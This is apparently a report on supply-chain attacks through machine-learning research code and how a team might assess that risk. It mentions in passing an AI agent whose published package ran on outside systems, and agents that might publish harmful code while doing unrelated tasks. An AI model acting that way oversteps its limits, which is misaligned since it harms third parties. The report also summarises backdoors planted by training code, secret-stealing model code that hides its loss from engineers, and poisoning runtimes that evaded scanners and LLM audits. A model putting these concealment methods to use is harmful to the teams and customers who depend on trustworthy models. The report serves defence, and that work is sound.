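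The first version worked only moderately well, because the noise disturbed the layers that keep the model's internal values in a standard range. Chen and Pattabiraman therefore also changed the model's design, adding a second set of these layers for the noise images. An image's average brightness and contrast determine which set the model uses.

In tests on five sets of images, with 12,500 training images from each, the complete attack identified an average of 99.99% of the training images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other images as training images. Tampering lowered the models' accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average and 2.9 at worst. A standard privacy test, which queries the model with the real images, identified 13.0% of training images in clean models and 12.9% in tampered ones. A company could therefore run the usual audit, get a normal result and publish a model that lets the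 attacker identify almost every image in its training set.

The attacker needs an exact copy of the image, since any change produces a different hash and different noise. Chen and Pattabiraman suggest altering the images slightly as a countermeasure. The attack nearly doubled training time, from 85 to 165 minutes, although a version that replaced some of the real images with noise took 108 minutes. The attack identified only 48% of training images on a model without the standardising layers.

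The exact-copy condition offers the malware team little protection, because malware often circulates as identical files and an attacker has their own copies. If the attack could be adapted to malware classifiers, which nobody in this study tried, the attacker might learn that one of the team's customers had found and submitted a particular file.

### Model code that memorises secrets

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, recovering text that the attacker had never seen. In their scenario, a company downloads a language model with custom code written by the attacker, fine-tunes it on private data without an internet connection, and then lets outsiders query the result. Apart from the custom code, the company controls everything, including the training scripts. Li and colleagues report that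 nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run custom code.

The code looks for secrets as the training text passes through the model. It can't read the text directly, because by then the text consists of tokens, the numbered word fragments that language models use. Instead, it looks up simple properties of each token and searches for suspicious combinations, such as an equals sign near a token that often appears in the names of password fields. It assigns an identifier to each secret it finds and creates a hidden training example with the identifier in the question and the secret in the answer. It shows the model this example repeatedly, and the attack recovered no secrets without this repetition.

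After the company puts the model online, the attacker asks it for the secret linked to each possible identifier. The answer includes a check code that the malicious code calculated from the secret, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model made up.

In the malicious loss functions above, the number that the training loop receives includes the extra losses. Li and colleagues avoided this with a small piece of algebra:

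reported loss = main loss + (hidden loss − constant copy of hidden loss)

The two terms in brackets cancel out, so the reported number is just the main loss. But the framework treats the copy as a constant, which has zero gradient, so the gradient of the hidden loss remains and the optimiser uses it to update the model. An engineer watching the loss during training sees an almost normal curve.

On a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, the attack exactly recovered 98.4% to 100% of secrets, depending on the task. Performance on the official task fell by 1% to 3%. Results were similar on three larger models from different developers. An earlier method that tampers only with a model's weights recovered none of the secrets.

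The researchers planted these secrets themselves because public datasets contain few real ones. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, which matches the share of private information in a collection of real emails. The attack was less effective with more secrets, and at 0.68% it recovered only 67% of them from the small model. In a separate test on the original emails, the search rules found 99% of the sensitive passages, but the researchers did not test whether a model would then memorise and reveal them.

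Four automatic code scanners raised no alerts about the malicious code. Li and colleagues also had two language models audit it: Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. Neither model identified the attack in any audit, and both described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance. The researchers think a person who carefully traced how data moves through the code might find the attack.

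Training with differential privacy, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model, stopped the attack completely but also removed more than half of the improvement expected from fine-tuning. Chen and Pattabiraman found a similar trade-off with their own attack, whose success rate fell below 5% while accuracy dropped by 14 points. Gradient shaping, which did nothing against the "hen" backdoor, is a mild form of this protection. The experiments used different settings, and the attacks also had different goals. A model that memorises a password has to learn a great deal from a single example, whereas it can learn a trigger that appears in every batch from many examples. Differential privacy is therefore likely to be better at protecting secrets than at preventing backdoors. Li and colleagues also warn that malicious code inside the training process could switch it off.

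### Compilers and runtimes

Few users look at the software below the training code, such as the compiler, which translates a trained model into efficient instructions for a particular chip. Gao and colleagues cite ImpNet, a 2022 attack by Clifford and colleagues that puts a backdoor into the compiled version of a neural network. A team could find its source code, data and trained weights clean and still give its customers a backdoored product.

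A runtime is the program that carries out a model's calculations. Many runtimes accept extensions from other developers, because no single developer can support every type of chip. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a runtime that can both train and run models. During training, the extension can read and change the gradients before the optimiser uses them.

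Their main attack makes data poisoning far more effective. An accomplice adds a faint pattern that looks like random noise to a poisoned image, then uploads the image to a public dataset. The extension checks every image for this pattern. When it finds a match, it removes the pattern, adds the image to each of the next 200 batches, and multiplies the image's effect on the weights by five. Together these steps increase the image's influence by a factor of 1,000, so poisoning 0.02% of the data has the same effect as poisoning 20%.

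With the extension, one poisoned image was enough for a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image datasets. Without it, a simple backdoor attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on one of these datasets, even when 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. The malware team already accepts samples from strangers and relies on each sample having little influence, a protection that a malicious runtime would remove.

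The same extension can steal a company's training settings, such as the learning rate, which may have taken weeks of computing to find. It hides them in the finished weights or trains the model to reveal them when asked certain harmless-looking questions. An accomplice recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset. Five malware scanners found nothing wrong with the extension.

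Both attacks need an accomplice who has agreed on a secret with the extension's author. They also depend on the runtime, because ONNX Runtime gives extensions unusually wide access during training, while PyTorch and Nvidia's TensorRT give them less. Signing a package doesn't help if its author is the attacker, because the signature only identifies who released it.

### Laboratory results and real incidents

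All the success rates in this section come from researchers who attacked their own models. None of them tried to get malicious code into a project that other people used, so the rates measure how well the attacks work once a victim runs the code, not how easily an attacker could get a victim to run it. Most of the experiments also used standard image or text datasets.

There is little evidence of real cases. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the real supply-chain attacks on machine-learning frameworks had all targeted the computer's operating system, as in the PyTorch incident. Chen and Pattabiraman say that code poisoning has occurred in real machine-learning codebases, but they cite three sources for this only in passing. The closest case Gao and colleagues mention was at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which dismissed an intern in 2024 for sabotaging an AI project. The intern already had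 access, so the case shows that someone was willing to sabotage a model, but not that an outsider has done it through published code.

The lack of known cases offers limited reassurance, because victims can't be expected to notice an attack. The PyTorch malware sent stolen files across the internet, where other people could detect it. A backdoored classifier behaves normally until an input contains its trigger, and even then the malware-detection team would see one missed file among many.

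## Why defence studies leave these attacks out of scope

Three years after showing that a malicious loss function can plant a backdoor, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov published *Mithridates*, a method for making models harder to backdoor. Its threat model covers only poisoned data. They assume that the team training the model trusts the training environment, whether its own or an outside provider's. They put attacks on the supply chain or the training infrastructure out of scope, citing their own earlier attack as one example.

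### What Mithridates measures

The method estimates how much of the training data an attacker has to poison before a model learns a backdoor. An engineer adds a trigger and a false label to a small share of the training samples, trains the model, and tests it on inputs that all contain the trigger. She repeats this with other shares and plots how often the backdoor works at each one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the share at which the curve stops steepening and starts to level off (its inflection point) the resistance point. As a simpler substitute, they suggest the share at which the backdoor's accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

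Researchers can't test every possible backdoor, so they use one that is deliberately easy to learn, a patch that covers 5% of the image and is paired with a common label. Realistic backdoors have smaller or subtler triggers and need more poisoned samples, so the easy one gives a rough lower limit on the number needed. A much larger patch would be pointless, because an attacker who can cover that much of an image can fool a model without poisoning it. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the resistance point was 0.006% of the training set, or three images.

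The second part of the method searches for training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that raise the resistance point without reducing accuracy much. In the experiments, the resistance point rose by a factor of three to five.

All of this depends on counting poisoned samples in the stored data. A malicious loss function makes its poisoned copies in memory, so the backdoor can work even when none of the stored data is poisoned, and the resistance point is then meaningless. The effort of poisoning data also grows roughly with the number of samples, since each may require another account or another way past a moderator, while an attacker who alters the training code does the work once, however large the training set is.

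Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that attacks that change the loss are feasible only if the victim's training environment is compromised. This is correct, but "compromised" suggests a break-in, and a team can also bring the malicious code in itself by cloning a repository and running its training script.

### Where other papers draw the line

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of attacks and defences for comparing methods, divides backdoor attacks into two classes. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker can change only the training data. In a "training controllable" attack, the attacker controls both the data and the training process. Nine of the 16 attacks in the collection are in the first class. The other seven, including the blind attack with the malicious loss function, are in the second.

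The blind attack, in which the attacker supplies only code, doesn't fit well among attacks where the attacker trains the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a blind attacker is weaker than one who trains the model. A defender who receives a finished model can examine it with honest tools, but one who trains a model with the attacker's code unknowingly runs the attack. The table in which Wu and colleagues classify 27 defences has columns for a backdoored model, some clean data and a poisoned dataset as inputs, but none for training code.

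*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which presents a method for removing backdoors from language models, has the same gap. It covers two situations. In one, the defender trains the model and controls the training algorithm, while the attacker inserts poisoned examples into the data. In the other, the attacker controls the training and hands over a backdoored model. A team that trains its own model with somebody else's malicious script is in neither situation. Both situations also require that the code running the defence is not malicious.

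*Chameleon* (2026) uses machine learning to help computers that control physical equipment recover from attacks on their memory. It assumes that no attacker can interfere with training, even by poisoning the data, on the grounds that training usually happens in a controlled environment isolated from outside changes. It also assumes that honest developers wrote the core system software, though their code may contain bugs. Isolation is weak protection against attacks through research code, because the team itself brings the code into the isolated environment. Li and colleagues' attack on fine-tuning, for instance, needed no internet connection during training.

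Of these studies, *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) excludes such attacks most explicitly. It presents a framework that runs published defences together to see which ones interfere with each other. It assumes that the framework's operators fully control every machine, and it lists "supply chain attacks through research code" as an example of what it leaves out. According to the paper, regular risk assessment addresses these attacks.

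Even a study of the security of research artifacts can leave out deliberately malicious code. In Rani, the attacker can supply data files, settings and command-line arguments, but cannot change the code. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses that honest authors left behind, but it does not cover harmful code that an author added on purpose.

A handful of papers can't show how common the exclusion is. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, all from nine leading conferences except for two widely used earlier defences. About 33% of the defences work during training, a category in which, by the review's definition, the defender controls the entire training procedure. Nearly 60% work on a finished model. Abad and colleagues list code poisoning as a separate way to plant a backdoor, alongside tampering with data or weights. But they didn't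 record whether each paper excludes supply-chain attacks, so the share that does so explicitly is unknown. Many researchers probably adopt the assumptions that come with their defence's category.

### Reasons for the exclusion

Most of these papers spend no more than a sentence on why they exclude such attacks, but there is a fuller case to make.

One reason is that an experiment should change one thing at a time. Sharma and colleagues compare a model's scores with and without a particular defence, treating a change of more than 2% as moderate interference and more than 5% as severe. If somebody had tampered with one of the defences, the framework would report the damage as interference between tools, so the researchers need intact tools to study how combinations behave.

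Defence studies that leave out malicious code can mislead readers, because a company faces poisoned data and malicious code together, and someone who reads only "resists backdoors" in an abstract will expect protection from both. That misreading doesn't make the results wrong, and researchers still have unfinished work within the narrower scope. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small, simple images, and that researchers almost never tried attackers who knew about the defence. Closing those gaps seems a better use of the next experiment than adding a second kind of attack.

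Another reason is that nobody can usefully test a defence while the attacker controls its code. The attacker can delete the defence and leave only the line that prints "no backdoor found". Every method would fail this test, however good it was, so researchers couldn't use it to compare methods.

This argument is sound for the defence's own code, but many papers exclude far more than that. An attacker might control only the loss function, or one dependency, and leave the defence intact. The experiments with blind backdoors tested this case by running unmodified detection tools on models trained with a malicious loss. Studies of defences that work during training could do the same.

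*Training Witnesses* (2026) goes further and treats the training program as hostile. The attacker controls the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage, and may collude with the program that produces evidence about the training run. A separate verifier, which knows the model's initial state, checks that evidence. The scheme relies on a disguised virtual machine that measures the rest of the system and derives cryptographic keys. It assumes that the attacker can't imitate, copy or alter this virtual machine without spoiling the evidence, and that the verifier can be trusted.

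The scheme therefore still requires trust, but in two components instead of a whole training codebase, which is an improvement if those components are easier to protect. The attacker in this scheme also has a different aim: to pass off forged information about a training run as genuine. *PASTA-4-PHT* (2024), a system for auditing code that researchers send to places where health data is stored, has a similar limit. It checks the code for malicious content, but assumes that nobody has tampered with the audit system and leaves ways to bypass it out of scope.

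The third reason is that software engineers already have methods for handling untrusted code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several, including signed files, hashes, sandboxed model loading and dependency scanning. Machine-learning researchers have little to add to a signature scheme, and reviewers might reasonably ask why a paper on data poisoning included one.

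However, the survey recommends that machine-learning operations adopt these methods, which suggests that many teams don't yet use them. Some of the tools are also unreliable. Digregorio and colleagues found flaws in loaders that were supposed to be safe. Most of the tools were designed to stop code from reading files or contacting servers. Li and colleagues observe that measures at this level don't inspect the calculations a training program is allowed to make, which are all a blind backdoor needs.

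Some methods, though, can detect a change to the code without analysing its effect on the model. If the team has reviewed one version of a repository and recorded its hash, a matching hash shows that nobody has changed the files since. This doesn't help if the reviewed version was already malicious and the reviewer missed it. Existing methods are therefore much better at stopping later tampering than at finding a backdoor that was there from the start.

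### A published defence is also research code

None of the three reasons accounts for how the team gets the defence, which is usually from a repository that belongs to strangers. Adopting a defence against poisoned data then gives a new group of people a chance to poison the code, and the study's results don't cover that case.

The exposure is considerable because defences need deep access to the pipeline. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list what eight defences require to argue that ordinary engineers won't adopt them, but the list also shows what an attacker could reach. The last column of the table below gives one thing a malicious version of each defence could do.

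| Defence | What a team has to add | What a malicious version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled training | Extra learning stages and custom data processing, making training 3 to 12 times slower | Plant a backdoor at any stage |
| Incompatibility clustering | A custom algorithm for splitting the data, followed by retraining | Keep poisoned samples and discard clean ones |
| RAB | 1,000 models and a step that certifies the result | Certify a backdoored model |
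| SCAn | A five-step procedure that runs when the model is in use | Change the answer to a customer's query |
| UNICORN | Two extra models and 744 lines of custom code | Report that a backdoored model is clean |

One person can read 744 lines, but that count presumably excludes the libraries that the code imports. A malicious loss function also slows training, but people are unlikely to notice if they already expect the defence to make training several times slower.

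Sharma and colleagues give an idea of what adoption involves. They started with 35 papers on defences, including privacy and fairness as well as backdoors. Eleven had no public code. They dropped four more because their code handled tabular data instead of images, and six because of bugs they couldn't fix. Of the 14 that worked, some ran unchanged, while the rest needed newer packages, a newer version of Python or different function calls.

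A repaired defence was accepted if its results were within 3% of the published ones. This is a reasonable test of whether a defence works, but a tampered copy could pass it, because the blind backdoors lowered accuracy on the official task by less than one percentage point.

Landseer also puts each defence in its own container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. This is meant to keep incompatible software versions apart, though a container can also limit what a malicious program reaches on the machine. Each defence still reads the previous stage's output from one folder and writes its results to another for the next stage, so a malicious defence could pass on a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model without leaving its container.

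A defence can still be worth using. The malware team already accepts samples from strangers, and the CIFAR-10 result suggests that a very small number can be enough for an attack. New samples arrive every day, whereas the team can examine one version of a repository and keep using it. The team would need to weigh the added exposure against the benefit, and the defence paper reports only the benefit.

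The malware team could also get some protection without putting new code into production. The search in *Mithridates* produces a list of settings, so the team could run it on an isolated machine and copy only the numbers into its own pipeline. A malicious version might recommend bad settings, but an engineer can check whether a learning rate is plausible. The gain may be small, since a three- to fivefold increase on that CIFAR-10 model would mean that an attacker needed 9 to 15 poisoned images instead of three.

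### Who depends on other people's code

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions in research on six kinds of attack with what companies do. Between April and July 2023 they collected anonymous questionnaire answers from 271 people who worked with AI in industry, recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn, other social media and Slack groups. Of these, 201 answered all 43 questions. About half of the respondents had models in production.

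Of the survey's respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and 24.3% used no third-party models. When asked how they developed models, 90.5% mentioned their own code, 88.8% open-source code and 36.5% proprietary tools. Only 6.6% reported that the public had access to their training data.

These figures don't show that researchers have been studying the wrong attack. Many respondents whose own data was closed had taken some of it from public sources, which outsiders can poison before a company downloads them, so the figure for closed data understates exposure to poisoning. The figure for open-source code probably overstates exposure to code attacks, because it presumably includes mature libraries such as PyTorch along with one-off research repositories, and using a library doesn't mean that an attacker can change it. Still, almost nobody in the sample wrote all of their code alone, so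 assuming that the code is trustworthy includes trusting code written by other people.

Grosse and colleagues discuss manipulated libraries only briefly. They note that an attacker first has to get the library onto the victim's machine, and suggest studying whether companies check hashes. They estimate their survey's margin of error at about 6%, which is probably too low because the sample wasn't random. Respondents came mostly from Europe and North America, and habits may have changed since 2023.

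An earlier survey of 139 practitioners offers some support for leaving these attacks to ordinary security. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) found that practitioners seemed to worry more about threats such as poor access control and stolen computing resources than about attacks on the models themselves. But a company can worry about access control and still not check who wrote its loss function.

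### Whether ordinary risk assessment covers the rest

Of the researchers cited above, only Sharma and colleagues claim that regular risk assessment addresses the attacks they exclude. The others rely on isolation or a trusted environment, or limit what the attacker can do. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the brain, makes the related claim that attacks on machine-learning pipelines use the same routes as attacks on general cloud systems. The routes may be the same, but the damage can be different. The survey's examples include an attacker who gradually corrupts a retraining loop, which a checklist written for web servers is unlikely to mention.

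Taken literally, the claim about risk assessment is true but doesn't promise much. Risk assessment is a procedure, and people can use it for any risk they think of. It covers malicious research code in a particular team only under certain conditions:

1. The team lists the research code among the things that could harm it, including the defence, its dependencies and any fragments that someone has copied.
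2. Somebody considers what the code could do to the model as well as to the machine.
3. The team has at least one control that could prevent or detect each kind of harm.
4. A named person decides whether to accept the risk that remains, and reconsiders when the code changes.

Many organisations can meet these conditions for attacks on the machine with their existing staff and tools. Security departments know about stolen passwords and malicious packages, and their controls apply to research code as to any other program.

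Attacks on the model are harder to assess. A security specialist may not know that a loss function can plant a backdoor, and a machine-learning engineer may assume that the security department has approved the repository. An assessment that only recommends running the code in a sandbox fails the second and third conditions, because the sandbox has to let the code produce a model. The claim therefore holds for model corruption only if someone who understands training takes part. Even then, the team may have no control that reliably detects a well-hidden backdoor, though it can record that gap and decide whether to go ahead.

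### How to read a threat model

A paper on a defence is written without knowledge of a particular team's pipeline, so the team has to assess the threat model itself. It should do this in three steps before relying on the defence.

A reader can list what a paper trusts by starting with its explicit exclusions, which are easy to find. To find the implicit assumptions, the reader can ask what the attacker is not allowed to change and what the experimenters supplied themselves. A common example is a set of samples known to be clean, which Abad and colleagues call a standard assumption in research on backdoor defences. It helps to write each item as a sentence that begins "The results hold if".

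A team can ask who controls each item in its own pipeline. The answer should name people, accounts or organisations, including those the team has never dealt with. For code, the team itself is seldom the complete answer, because the maintainers of every dependency can also change what runs.

The team should record each unmet assumption as a risk, stating who could exploit it, how, and with what consequences. If nobody knows whether an assumption is met, the team should treat it as unmet until someone finds out.

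Suppose the paper on the malware team's defence reports tests with up to 10% of the training data poisoned. The method needs 500 clean reference samples and starts from the authors' pretrained weights. The paper puts supply-chain attacks out of scope and doesn't test the defence against attackers who know about it. The team might fill in the following table.

| The results hold if | Who controls this in the team's pipeline | Risk to record |
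|---|---|---|
| Attackers poison no more than 10% of the samples | Customers and contributors to public collections; the team has set no limit | One contributor supplies more than 10% |
| The 500 reference samples are clean | An analyst, who picks them from customers' uploads | Poisoned samples enter the reference set |
| The training code is honest | The defence's authors, anyone else who can change their repository, and the maintainers of its dependencies | The code plants a backdoor during training |
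| Nobody has tampered with the training machine | The team's administrator, and the author of any package that runs there | A package steals credentials or alters other jobs |
| The pretrained weights are clean | The authors and the site that hosts the file | The classifier inherits a backdoor |
| Attackers don't know about the defence | The team, which plans to name it in a blog post for customers | Attackers design samples that evade it |

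Only the third and fourth rows, and perhaps the fifth, fall under the paper's exclusion of supply-chain attacks. The others are ordinary experimental assumptions, which the team would have missed if it had looked only for the words "out of scope". Two have easy remedies. The analyst can choose reference samples from a better source, and the team can leave the defence's name out of the blog post.

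The entry for the third row needs more detail than fits in a table. It might read: "Someone who can change the defence's repository or one of its dependencies adds code that makes the classifier accept malware containing a chosen string. The paper's results do not cover this case. Customers would receive the backdoored model." The team can't yet estimate how likely this is, but it can add a specific event to its inventory.

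## Setting up the risk assessment

A risk assessment can start from one event, but it also needs a list of all the outside code and files the malware team runs, and a set of similar events for the important items. Government agencies have published methods for this that explain the procedure well but leave much of the machine-learning detail to the team.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) describes the general method. NIST (2012) released the current revision long before the incidents described above. An organisation prepares the assessment, carries it out, tells decision-makers the results and keeps the assessment up to date. When NIST released the draft, FedScoop listed the factors to assess: threat sources (who or what could cause harm), threat events (what they might do), vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. NIST meant the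 guide for large and small organisations, including software developers.

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) applies risk management to suppliers. This NIST publication, SP 800-161, is now in Revision 1, with updates from November 2024. It calls for an organisation to have a strategy, policies, plans and risk assessments covering products and services. NIST's *C-SCRM Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions proposed updates and attributes supply-chain risk to a lack of visibility, understanding and control over how others develop and deliver what an organisation acquires. Research code is unusual because the team can read every line of the repository but has no contract with its authors and no say in what they change.

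NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary and covers security as well as harms such as unfairness. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Traceability is the part of the framework that is useful for an inventory. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the framework stresses documenting a system's data, inputs, design, development and outputs.

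AI 100-2, the NIST taxonomy of attacks, provides a vocabulary but not a procedure for assessing risk. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and gives the attacks codes so that two teams can check they mean the same one.

None of these four documents appears to treat research code as a separate category. AI 100-2 comes closest because it covers "source code control", which lets an attacker change third-party libraries. A team could work through the other three without listing the repositories its engineers had cloned.

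*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), is closer to the team's situation. The Australian government produced it with NCSC-NZ and agencies from six other countries. They recommend an initial assessment that is repeated regularly, threat modelling, an inventory of components and an incident response plan. They also give a question to ask about each risk, such as how an organisation ensures its dependencies don't introduce vulnerabilities.

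The guidance doesn't mention research code either. It gives AI 100-2 codes for most of the risks to data and models, but for none of the software risks. The software chapter covers flawed libraries, misleading package names and malware, while the chapter on models mostly covers infected files and altered parameters. Neither chapter describes training code that plants a backdoor, so a team could answer every question and still overlook a malicious loss function.

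### The Oxford report

Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looks at how organisations cope in practice. Plexal is a British innovation company, and GCSCC is the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. They reviewed existing work, ran a multiple-choice survey and held a workshop in September 2025. Eighteen people from 13 organisations answered the survey, and 17 people from 10 organisations attended the workshop. Participants came from government, banking, defence, technology and several other fields.

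Of the 18 respondents, some of whom were colleagues, 14 (78%) said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) said theirs had changed suppliers because of problems with trust or compliance. People who attend a workshop on AI supply chains probably know more about their own supply chains than most, so the true share with poor visibility could well be higher, but the sample is too small to tell.

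The workshop's results are more useful to the malware team than the percentages. Plexal and GCSCC divide the supply chain into five layers, from hardware to user interfaces, and identify 11 "grey zones" in which control or accountability is unclear. These include open-source dependencies, which lack formal oversight; build tooling, which often updates itself and may have several teams or vendors maintaining it; and shadow IT, meaning tools people use without official approval. Plexal and GCSCC also warn that people can easily start proof-of-concept projects that nobody controls.

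They never mention research code, though the team's chosen defence could fall into all three of those grey zones. Their supply-chain diagram includes loss functions, but their case study of backdoors lists five attack routes, four through data and one through a model's weights. Tampered training code is missing from that list too.

### Building the inventory

Each entry in the inventory describes something that came from outside and that runs in the team's pipeline or affects what runs there. Five fields are enough to begin with:

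- **Source:** where the team got it, including any site or colleague it passed through on the way.
- **Exact version:** for a repository, the commit hash, which identifies one state of all its files; for a single file, the file's own hash. "Latest" is not a version.
- **Owner:** the person on the team who answers for it, who is usually not its author.
- **Credentials within reach:** every password, key or token that the code could read where it runs, whether or not it needs them.
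- **Where its output goes:** the files, models and people that receive what it produces.

The credentials show how far an attacker could get from a compromised machine, and the output shows how far a corrupted model would spread.

People forget what they have installed, so the team should start from the places where code runs. These include the engineers' laptops, the training machine, the build service and the nightly retraining job. For each one, somebody lists the code it runs and where that code came from.

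Copied fragments are the hardest to find because they look like the team's own work. Someone can search the codebase for function names from the defence's repository and for large blocks of code added in a single change. Asking the engineers what they have pasted in will probably reveal more, as long as nobody gets into trouble for answering.

requirements.txt may name only the top-level dependencies, so the team needs a list of everything pip installed. The team should make this list on a machine with nothing worth stealing, because even listing packages with pip can run malicious start-up files.

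Six people can't write several hundred entries by hand, but they can treat the whole Python environment as one entry, attach a generated list of its packages, and write separate entries only for the packages that matter most. NIST's fact sheet recommends identifying the components that are most vulnerable and whose compromise would do the most damage. For this team, those would include any package that calculates the loss or reads the training samples.

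The risk assessment needs an entry for model weights and for any code that a loader downloads with them. It also needs entries for build tools and security scanners, which are easy to forget because they aren't part of the product. Scanners often read the entire codebase and run with the build job's keys, and in one recent incident the attackers got in through a compromised scanner.

The team's first attempt might look like this:

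| Entry | Source | Exact version | Owner | Credentials within reach | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence repository | Authors' GitHub page | Commit 7c41e0b | The engineer who cloned it | Her SSH key and cloud token | Test models |
| Copied filter and training loop | The same repository, through a colleague | Unknown | The engineer who copied them | The production account's key to the sample store | Every retrained classifier |
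| Python environment | PyPI | Generated list with hashes | The engineer who cloned the repository | Her SSH key and cloud token | Test models |
| Pretrained weights | Link in the readme | File hash | The analyst | Those of any program that loads them | The classifier's starting weights |
| Build job | The team's own settings, plus tools from GitHub | Tools update themselves | Nobody | The key for publishing the classifier | Releases to customers |
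| Security scanner | Its developer's website | Updates itself | The security department | Those of the build job | Reports that the team relies on |

"Unknown" and "Nobody" are useful results in the table. Until the team works out which version of the filter it copied, it can't easily tell whether a problem the authors later report affects its own code. The team also now knows that nobody owns the job with the most valuable key.

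### What a software bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of the components in a piece of software. Tools can generate an SBOM, which saves the team much of the work on dependencies. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, replaces a US baseline from 2021. For each component, an SBOM should now give the producer, name, version, identifiers, hash, licence and relationship to other components. It should also state who made the list, when, and with what tool.

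The 2021 NTIA baseline for a software bill of materials (SBOM) required only top-level dependencies. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026), CISA's replacement requires all dependencies, however deep. People who write an SBOM must also distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding.

An SBOM should also record the stage at which it was generated, which matters for research code with loose version requirements. A list made from the repository before installation shows only what the authors requested. The team needs a list made after installation, because it shows what the engineer actually installed. Few research authors are likely to supply any SBOM, so the team will have to make its own.

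Models don't fit easily into a list of software packages. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that an ordinary SBOM leaves out the documents that describe how developers built and trained a model. CISA added no fields for AI and refers readers to a separate list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). That list covers a model's producer, its hash, the model it was derived from and how its developers produced the weights. It also describes how data moves between the parts of a system, which would help the team fill in the "where its output goes" field.

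The G7 list is voluntary and, as its authors acknowledge, not enough by itself. Allan Friedman, who used to lead CISA's work on SBOMs, liked much of it but told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that many of its categories are hard to measure or even define consistently across organisations. The malware team could reasonably adopt the few fields that identify its weights and leave the rest for later.

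Even a good SBOM has gaps that matter here. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* observes that CISA's baseline includes no way to confirm that a list is accurate or complete. A digital signature shows who signed an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have missed something.

A tool is likely to miss copied fragments. CISA's format lets an author record that one component derives largely from another, which works for a modified copy of a whole project. But a function pasted into the team's own file is no longer a separate component, and many tools would therefore not detect it. An ordinary SBOM also has no field for the credentials the code can reach, because these depend on where the team runs it.

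An SBOM also doesn't show whether a component is malicious. An accurate SBOM from a machine with the bad PyTorch nightly build would have listed torchtriton with a version and a hash, and the entry could have looked normal. Once PyTorch published its warning, a team could have used such lists to search all its machines for torchtriton in a few minutes.

### From entries to scenarios

An inventory shows what the team depends on but not what could go wrong, so the team also writes scenarios. Each scenario has an attacker, an entry point, an action and a harm, which correspond roughly to the threat sources, vulnerabilities, threat events and impacts in SP 800-30. The team assesses likelihood in the next stage.

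A good scenario names an entry from the inventory and describes an action that a particular person could look for. "A supply-chain attack compromises our pipeline" is too vague, because nobody could say how likely it is or what would prevent it. The event that the team took from the defence paper's threat model already has an entry point, an action and a harm, but its attacker is only "someone who can change the defence's repository", with no stated motive.

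Criminals usually want something they can sell or use, such as passwords or computing power. NCSC-NZ and its partners mention an AI library that attackers compromised in 2024, causing people who installed it to mine cryptocurrency without knowing it. Attackers like these don't need to know that the malware team exists, because they can publish a malicious package and wait for someone to install it.

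States can be more patient and more selective. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early report that machine-learning applications were becoming valuable targets for Chinese and Russian government hackers. Its evidence was their record of attacking traditional software, so it doesn't show that a state has poisoned anyone's training code. But a government that spies on one of the team's customers would clearly benefit from a classifier that fails to flag its malware.

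A hijacked maintainer is an honest person whose account an attacker has taken over. The attacker is still a criminal or a state, but the team should write these scenarios separately, because the authors' good reputation does not protect against a stolen account. Research projects may be especially exposed, since the maintainer may be a student who left the university years ago, and perhaps nobody would notice an unexpected change.

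AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks, are a newer source of attacks. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a package its model had published had run on outside systems. If a person tells an agent to attack, the person is the attacker. But an agent might also publish something harmful while pursuing a task that has nothing to do with its victims. Asking who would want to attack is therefore a poor way to rule out scenarios. For agents, the team should write down what an agent could do and leave out the motive.

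The team's own coding assistant is also worth assessing. If it can install packages, it is an entry point, because it may install one that no engineer has heard of.

The team should choose which harms to consider as carefully as it chooses which attackers to consider. Smith and Ingram argue that traditional security assessments often overlook what attackers may want from an AI system. Besides stealing access and moving through a network, an attacker may want to slow the system down, make it less accurate or flood it with false alarms. So for each important entry, the team should try to write one scenario that ends with a compromised machine and one that ends with a corrupted model.

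Here are four for the malware team:

| Harm to | Attacker | Entry point | Action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
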